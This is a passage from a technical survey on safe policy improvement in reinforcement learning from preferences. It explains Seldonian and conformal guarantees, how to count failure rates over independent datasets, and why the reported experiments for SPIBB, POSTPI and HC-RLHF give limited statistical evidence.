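E over y of [ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0 for each prompt x.

The penalty applies only to costs above zero, so costs below zero do not offset them. In the example, the average penalty is 0.1 · 15 = 1.5 both before and after the ordinary answers change, so the policy can reduce it only by improving the dangerous answers.

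Low-cost answers can still offset high-cost ones within a single prompt. If 95% of a model's answers to a prompt have a cost of −1 and the other 5% have a cost of 15, the average cost is −0.2. A user who cannot accept any of the high-cost answers needs a limit on individual responses, like the one in SafeDPO.

The cost model's zero point also matters more when limits apply to individual prompts rather than to the average. A cost model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt can have a different arbitrary constant for each prompt. A single correction to the average level would be enough to interpret an average limit, but not a separate limit for each prompt. Fixing the level for every prompt requires harmful and harmless labels across a wide range of prompts.

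A held-out test can bound the share of answers that are unsafe, as judged by the cost model or by people. It cannot confirm that the answer to every prompt is safe, because the sample never includes every prompt. An extremely safe answer counts the same as one that is just safe enough, so it cannot make up for an unsafe one.

### Regulating a policy instead of rejecting it

If a candidate policy is good on most prompts but harmful on a few, a Seldonian test rejects it and the user goes back to the baseline. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) proposes instead to regulate such a policy so that its risk stays within the user's limit. The paper presents this as an advantage over Seldonian algorithms, which can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate a policy someone else trained.

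A general way to regulate a policy is to cap how many times more likely it can make each response than a safe baseline does. Suppose the baseline gives harmful responses 1% of the time and the new policy gives the same responses 20% of the time. A cap of 3 cuts their combined probability to 3%, while the harmless responses keep their 80%, assuming none exceeds the cap. After these values are rescaled to add up to 1, the capped policy gives harmful responses 3.6% of the time and keeps most of the new policy's changes.

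In practice nobody knows these rates, so the cap has to come from data. Conformal methods choose a setting like this cap using a calibration set, which is a sample of cases with known outcomes. They keep the risk on a new case below a chosen level on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. A Seldonian guarantee instead limits the share of datasets that lead to an unacceptable policy.

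A method can meet a limit on average risk but fail a Seldonian requirement. Suppose a method returns a policy with a 40% risk of harm for one dataset in ten, and a harmless policy for the other nine. Its average risk is 4%, so it meets an average limit of 5%, but it fails the Seldonian requirement that the risk be at most 5% for at least 95% of datasets. A second method returns a harmless policy for 96% of datasets and a policy that always causes harm for the other 4%. It also has an average risk of 4% and meets both requirements, but a single bad dataset has much worse consequences. *Conformal Policy Control* describes high-probability bounds as more conservative and as protecting against the worst outcomes, but they don't limit the harm within the permitted share of failures.

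A held-out safety test can check a policy from any source if its makers did not use the test data. The test does not change the policy, but candidate selection can. For example, an engineer could use the candidate-selection data, D_c, to choose a cap, apply it to the policy and run the safety test on the result. The mixing step of Thomas and colleagues similarly moves the candidate towards the initial policy before the test. The proof still applies because the modified policy is another candidate that does not depend on the held-out data.

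## How often do the methods return a worse policy, and how is that tested?

A proof that a method fails with probability at most δ depends on assumptions, and most of the preference methods described so far have no such proof. With or without a proof, researchers can run the whole algorithm on many separate datasets and count how often it returns a policy worse than the initial one. Most published results for these methods are instead averages over a few training runs, such as the average costs Gong and colleagues report for PreSa.

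### The experiment, step by step

Researchers can count failures only if they know the true reward, so they usually work in a simulator and hide the reward from the learning algorithm. The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a task with a known reward, and fix the algorithm's settings without using that reward.
2. Choose several initial policies of different quality and measure the true performance of each.
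3. Draw a new preference dataset, with new clips and new labels.
4. Run the complete algorithm on it, including any data split, reward fitting and safety test.
5. If the algorithm returns a new policy, measure that policy's true performance. If it keeps the initial policy or finds no solution, record that instead.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times for each initial policy, then report the failure rate, the acceptance rate and the gains.

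Step 3 matters because the guarantee is a probability over datasets. Training ten times on one dataset with different random seeds measures only the variation caused by the seed. In the earlier example with ten comparisons, the majority rule picks the worse action in 26% of datasets, but rerunning it on the same ten labels always gives the same answer.

Step 5 can take many episodes. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the new policy is worse than the initial one by 0.02. Even if the researchers know the initial policy's performance exactly, the new policy's average return over 30 episodes will fall below it only 59% of the time. Raising that to 97.5% takes about 2,400 episodes. With too few episodes, many of the "failures" and "improvements" that the researchers count are noise.

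Saving copies of a policy while it trains on the true reward is one way to get initial policies of different quality. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* tested a learned reward in the Atari game Breakout with four such copies, saved after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates. Its results also show why step 5 needs the true reward. A policy that did nothing had a high average return under the learned reward functions, and the only sign of a problem was that its return at the 5th percentile of the learned distribution was lower than that of the weakest saved copy.

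### Why the initial policy matters

A poor initial policy is easy to beat, so even a careless method will rarely return a worse one. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that the true performance of a method's policies varies between datasets, with a normal distribution of mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. For simplicity, assume that this distribution does not depend on the initial policy.

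A second version of the method adds a held-out test, which estimates the gain over the initial policy with a standard error of 0.05. This version accepts the new policy only if the estimated gain is at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to δ = 0.05. A rejected policy counts as a gain of zero in the table's average gains.

| Initial policy's performance | Failure rate, no test | Average gain, no test | Failure rate, with test | Acceptance rate, with test | Average gain, with test |
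|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under 0.01% | 0.40 | under 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.2% | 56% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 84% | −0.10 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.004 |

With the initial policy at 0.8, the version without a test fails in most runs. A researcher who tried only the initial policy at 0.3 would conclude that both versions are safe.

The version with a test returns a worse policy far less often than its 5% limit allows, because most candidates are either clearly better or clearly worse than the initial policy. The test makes the most mistakes on candidates only slightly worse than the initial policy. If every candidate were worse by 0.01, about 3.3% would pass. The measured failure rate of 0.3% therefore depends on the mix of candidates in that experiment and could be higher on a different task.

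The results are especially easy to interpret when the initial policy is optimal. No policy can improve on it, so every accepted policy that changes performance is a failure.

Many methods start training from the initial policy, so their results depend on it. A good initial policy helps these methods, but they can improve it only a little and can make it much worse.

If the initial policy is also the behaviour policy, changing it changes the data too. A near-optimal policy makes few mistakes, so its clips contain little information about how bad those mistakes are. Researchers can separate the effect of the initial policy from the effect of the data by using the same behaviour policy for every initial policy.

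They should also give the failure rate for each initial policy separately. Suppose they try ten initial policies with 30 runs each and see 12 failures in total. The overall failure rate is 4%, within a 5% limit. But if all 12 failures came from runs that started with the best initial policy, 40% of those runs failed.

### Why the failure rate is not enough

A low failure rate means little without the acceptance rate, because a method that always keeps the initial policy never fails. In the last row of the table, the test works as intended but accepts a new policy in only one run out of 20.

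Rejecting many candidates does not always reduce the average gain much. With the initial policy at 0.6, the test rejects 44% of candidates, but the average gain falls only from 0.10 to 0.09 because most of the rejected candidates were worse than the initial policy or only slightly better.

A high acceptance rate can be just as misleading. Suppose a method for a one-step task returns a policy that follows the initial policy 99% of the time and a new one 1% of the time. Its gain over the initial policy is then 1% of the new policy's gain. If the test estimates the gain directly from recorded data, the standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the mixture has the same acceptance and failure rates as the new policy would, even though it barely improves on the initial policy.

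The failure rate also ignores the size of the losses. Compare two methods over 100 runs:

| Method | Runs with a loss | Size of each loss | Gain in the other runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.094 |
| B | 30 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.070 |

Method B fails 30 times as often as method A, but many users would prefer it because its losses are negligible. Researchers can account for this by counting failures twice, first against the initial policy's performance and then against a bound set a small margin below it. The guarantee of Thomas and colleagues covers both counts because it applies to any lower bound on performance that the user selects. With a margin of 0.01, method B has no failures and method A still has one.

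### How SPIBB's tests measured the worst runs

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB, which copies the baseline where data are scarce, on a gridworld and on randomly generated tasks. For the random tasks, they set the baseline's quality at chosen points between a random policy and the best one. To account for the size of losses, they reported average performance over the worst 1% of runs as well as over all runs.

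In the gridworld, the worst-case average, taken over the worst 1% of runs, rarely fell below the baseline. When this average is at or above the baseline, at least one of those runs must have matched or beaten the baseline, so fewer than 1% of all runs can have fallen below it.

This measure requires many runs. The worst 1% of 1,000 runs is ten runs, but the worst 1% of 100 is only one, so a figure based on 100 runs is a poor guide to the result of another 100.

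Comparing results between baselines also requires a common scale. A natural choice is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, so that the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. This exaggerates small losses when the baseline is already good. If the best possible performance is 0.9, a loss of 0.02 scores about −0.03 for a baseline at 0.3, but −1 for a baseline at 0.88. Researchers who use this scale should therefore also report the unscaled losses.

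SPIBB learns from recorded rewards, so these tests do not show how often it would fail with rewards learned from comparisons.

### What POSTPI's experiments claim

POSTPI's guarantee concerns the true reward, which the algorithm never observes, and the six-step experiment measures this kind of safety. In their abstract, Tse and colleagues say that their Safety Gymnasium experiments succeeded, but give no failure rates or numbers of runs.

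The paper's summary in the Reinforcement Learning Journal's *Cover Pages* (2025) describes a training objective intended to make POSTPI return a new policy with high probability when the initial policy is suboptimal. Experiments with poor and middling initial policies can test whether it does, but testing the claim about how often POSTPI returns a worse policy also requires good initial policies.

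The objective uses value at risk (VaR), whereas PG-BROIL uses CVaR. For an uncertain reward, the VaR of the gain at the 5% level is the gain that the policy reaches or exceeds with 95% probability. CVaR is the average gain in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose a policy has a 96% probability of gaining 2 and a 4% probability of losing 50. Its VaR is 2, but its CVaR is −39.6. Maximising VaR would favour this policy over the initial one, but maximising CVaR would not.

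VaR fits the guarantee better because the guarantee limits only the probability of a loss. For the same reason, an evaluation of POSTPI should report the size of any losses as well as their number.

POSTPI's bounds also cover an error that an earlier method by Brown and colleagues left out, the error from estimating a policy's value under any given reward with a limited number of rollouts (trial episodes of the policy). If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 30 rollouts has a standard error of 0.09. A policy that is worse than the baseline by 0.05 would then look better 29% of the time, even if the reward and the baseline's performance were known exactly. Rollouts also require running the policy in the environment or in a model of it, so POSTPI is offline only in that the preference data are fixed.

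The summary lists PG-BROIL and a 2024 paper by Hejna and colleagues, presumably the conference version of CPL, among the methods that provide no performance guarantee. This classification reflects what the methods' inventors have proved, not measured failure rates. A method without a guarantee may still fail rarely on a given task, as the untested version does in the first row of the earlier table.

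### What 30 runs without a failure show

Chittepu and colleagues counted how often HC-RLHF failed, meaning that it returned a model whose average cost was above the threshold τ. They set τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, and used their smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) so that they could train it repeatedly. Each of the 30 runs used 1,000 records drawn at random from existing data, with repeats allowed (bootstrap resampling). They measured average cost on a large held-out dataset. No run failed, and every candidate passed the safety test.

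If a method fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 30, the bound is 9.5%, which is just below the 10% limit that Chittepu and colleagues set out to check but much too high to confirm a limit of 5% or 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
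|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to one initial policy or threshold. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10% for each of ten initial policies, researchers would need 51 runs per policy without a failure.

An experiment of the minimum size can also fail to confirm that a method meets the limit when it does. A method with a true failure rate of 3% will fail at least once in 29 runs about 59% of the time, and the experiment will then not confirm that its rate is below 10%. Researchers should plan for more runs than the minimum and decide on the number in advance.

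In the HC-RLHF trials, the safety test never rejected a candidate. Without the test, the researchers would have returned the same 30 models and still counted no failures. The trials are evidence that the training produced models with low learned costs, but they do not show that the test rejects bad ones. HC-RLHF trains against a much stricter limit than the test uses, which may explain why every candidate passed.

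In a separate experiment, the researchers could check the safety test without any retraining. They could take one model whose average cost is slightly above the limit, run the test thousands of times with a fresh sample of prompts each time, and count how often the model passes. At δ = 0.1 it should pass at most about 10% of the time. Repeating this at several thresholds would also reveal the error in the published algorithm, which compares the bound with zero regardless of the threshold. The 30 trials could not reveal this error because their threshold was zero.

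### Why resampled datasets are weaker evidence

The calculation for 30 runs assumes that each run uses a dataset drawn independently from the population of interest. Bootstrap datasets are all resampled from the same original data, so they share any flaw in it.

Suppose that one in ten original datasets is misleading, for example because it lacks an important kind of prompt. If the method fails on every resample of a misleading dataset and on no resample of a good one, its true failure rate is 10%. A researcher who collects 30 separate datasets will see no failures only about 4% of the time, while one who resamples a single dataset 30 times will see none 90% of the time. Thirty successes on resampled data therefore show that the method is stable when the records vary at random, but not that the original data were adequate.

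Resampling can also undermine the held-out test. If a researcher draws 1,000 records with replacement from a pool of 1,000, then uses 800 for training and 200 for testing, about 55% of the test records will also be in the training set, so the candidate policy is not independent of the test data. Dividing the pool before resampling prevents this. Drawing the 1,000 records from a pool of 76,000 instead reduces the overlap to about 1%.

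Chittepu and colleagues define HC-RLHF's dataset as a set of prompts, so the resampling seems to have varied the prompts but not the human labels behind the cost model. They also used that learned cost model in training, in the safety test and in their definition of failure. If it misses a kind of harm, all 30 runs can return harmful models and still count as successes.

A better experiment would train a new cost model on new labels in each run and judge the result by a standard that the algorithm has no access to. For language models, a larger "gold" model can provide that standard, as in the tests of AdvPO and BSPO.

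### One run at each of five thresholds

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 examples for the safety test.

The threshold determines how hard the test is, as the initial policy does in a test of improvement. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 without a held-out test, so these were too easy to show a difference between the methods. The methods differed only at −9 and −12, where Safe RLHF failed and HC-RLHF succeeded.

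Each method was run only once at each threshold, so the size of that difference is almost unknown. At −9, Safe RLHF's failure is compatible with any true failure rate above 5%, and HC-RLHF's success is compatible with any rate below 95%. If both methods failed half the time at −9 and −12, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of Safe RLHF failing and HC-RLHF succeeding at both thresholds. Even if HC-RLHF had the same failure rate at all five thresholds, its five successes would only show that the rate is below 45%.

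Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial cannot establish Safe RLHF's failure rate. They argue that the more important difference from HC-RLHF is that nobody can tell in advance at which thresholds Safe RLHF will produce a safe model. This is a good reason to use a safety test with any method, but it does not show how often HC-RLHF would fail at a threshold of −12. Checking that rate against δ = 0.1 would take at least 29 independent runs.

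### What simulated labels leave untested

Collecting new human labels for every run is slow. With 300 comparisons per run and ten seconds per comparison, 59 runs would take about 49 hours of labelling. Researchers therefore often use a program to generate the labels from the true reward, for example by sampling each label with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model.

An experiment that assumes the Bradley-Terry model can expose errors in the code, too few labels, or a normal approximation that fails on small samples. But if the algorithm assumes the same model, the experiment cannot show what happens when people's choices don't follow it.

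In the earlier example of careless labellers pressing the wrong button, a model fitted to unlimited data estimated a gain for a policy that was actually worse. With enough data, a method that relies on this estimate will accept the worse policy in nearly every run. If the simulated labels instead follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the same method will reject that policy in nearly every run, so the measured failure rate will be close to zero.

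Researchers can partly fill this gap by repeating the experiment with simulated labellers who are careless on 5%, 10% or 20% of labels, who want different things from one another, or who judge regret instead of return. The failure rate under each condition would show which departures from the model the method can tolerate.

The methods can also be tested with real labels, as in the driving experiment with PreSa. However, nobody has a record of the true reward for what people want, so other people have to judge the resulting policies. Their judgements are also noisy, and a policy can win most comparisons even if its expected reward is lower.

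A compromise is to have people label clips from a simulator that also computes a score, as Bakshi and Bose did with the robot and the drawer. The labels then contain real human errors, and researchers can use the score to count failures. Some of these failures may only reflect a difference between the score and what the labellers cared about, such as smooth movement. Researchers would also need to collect new labels for each run, because any mistake that the labellers made consistently in one set would appear in every dataset resampled from it.
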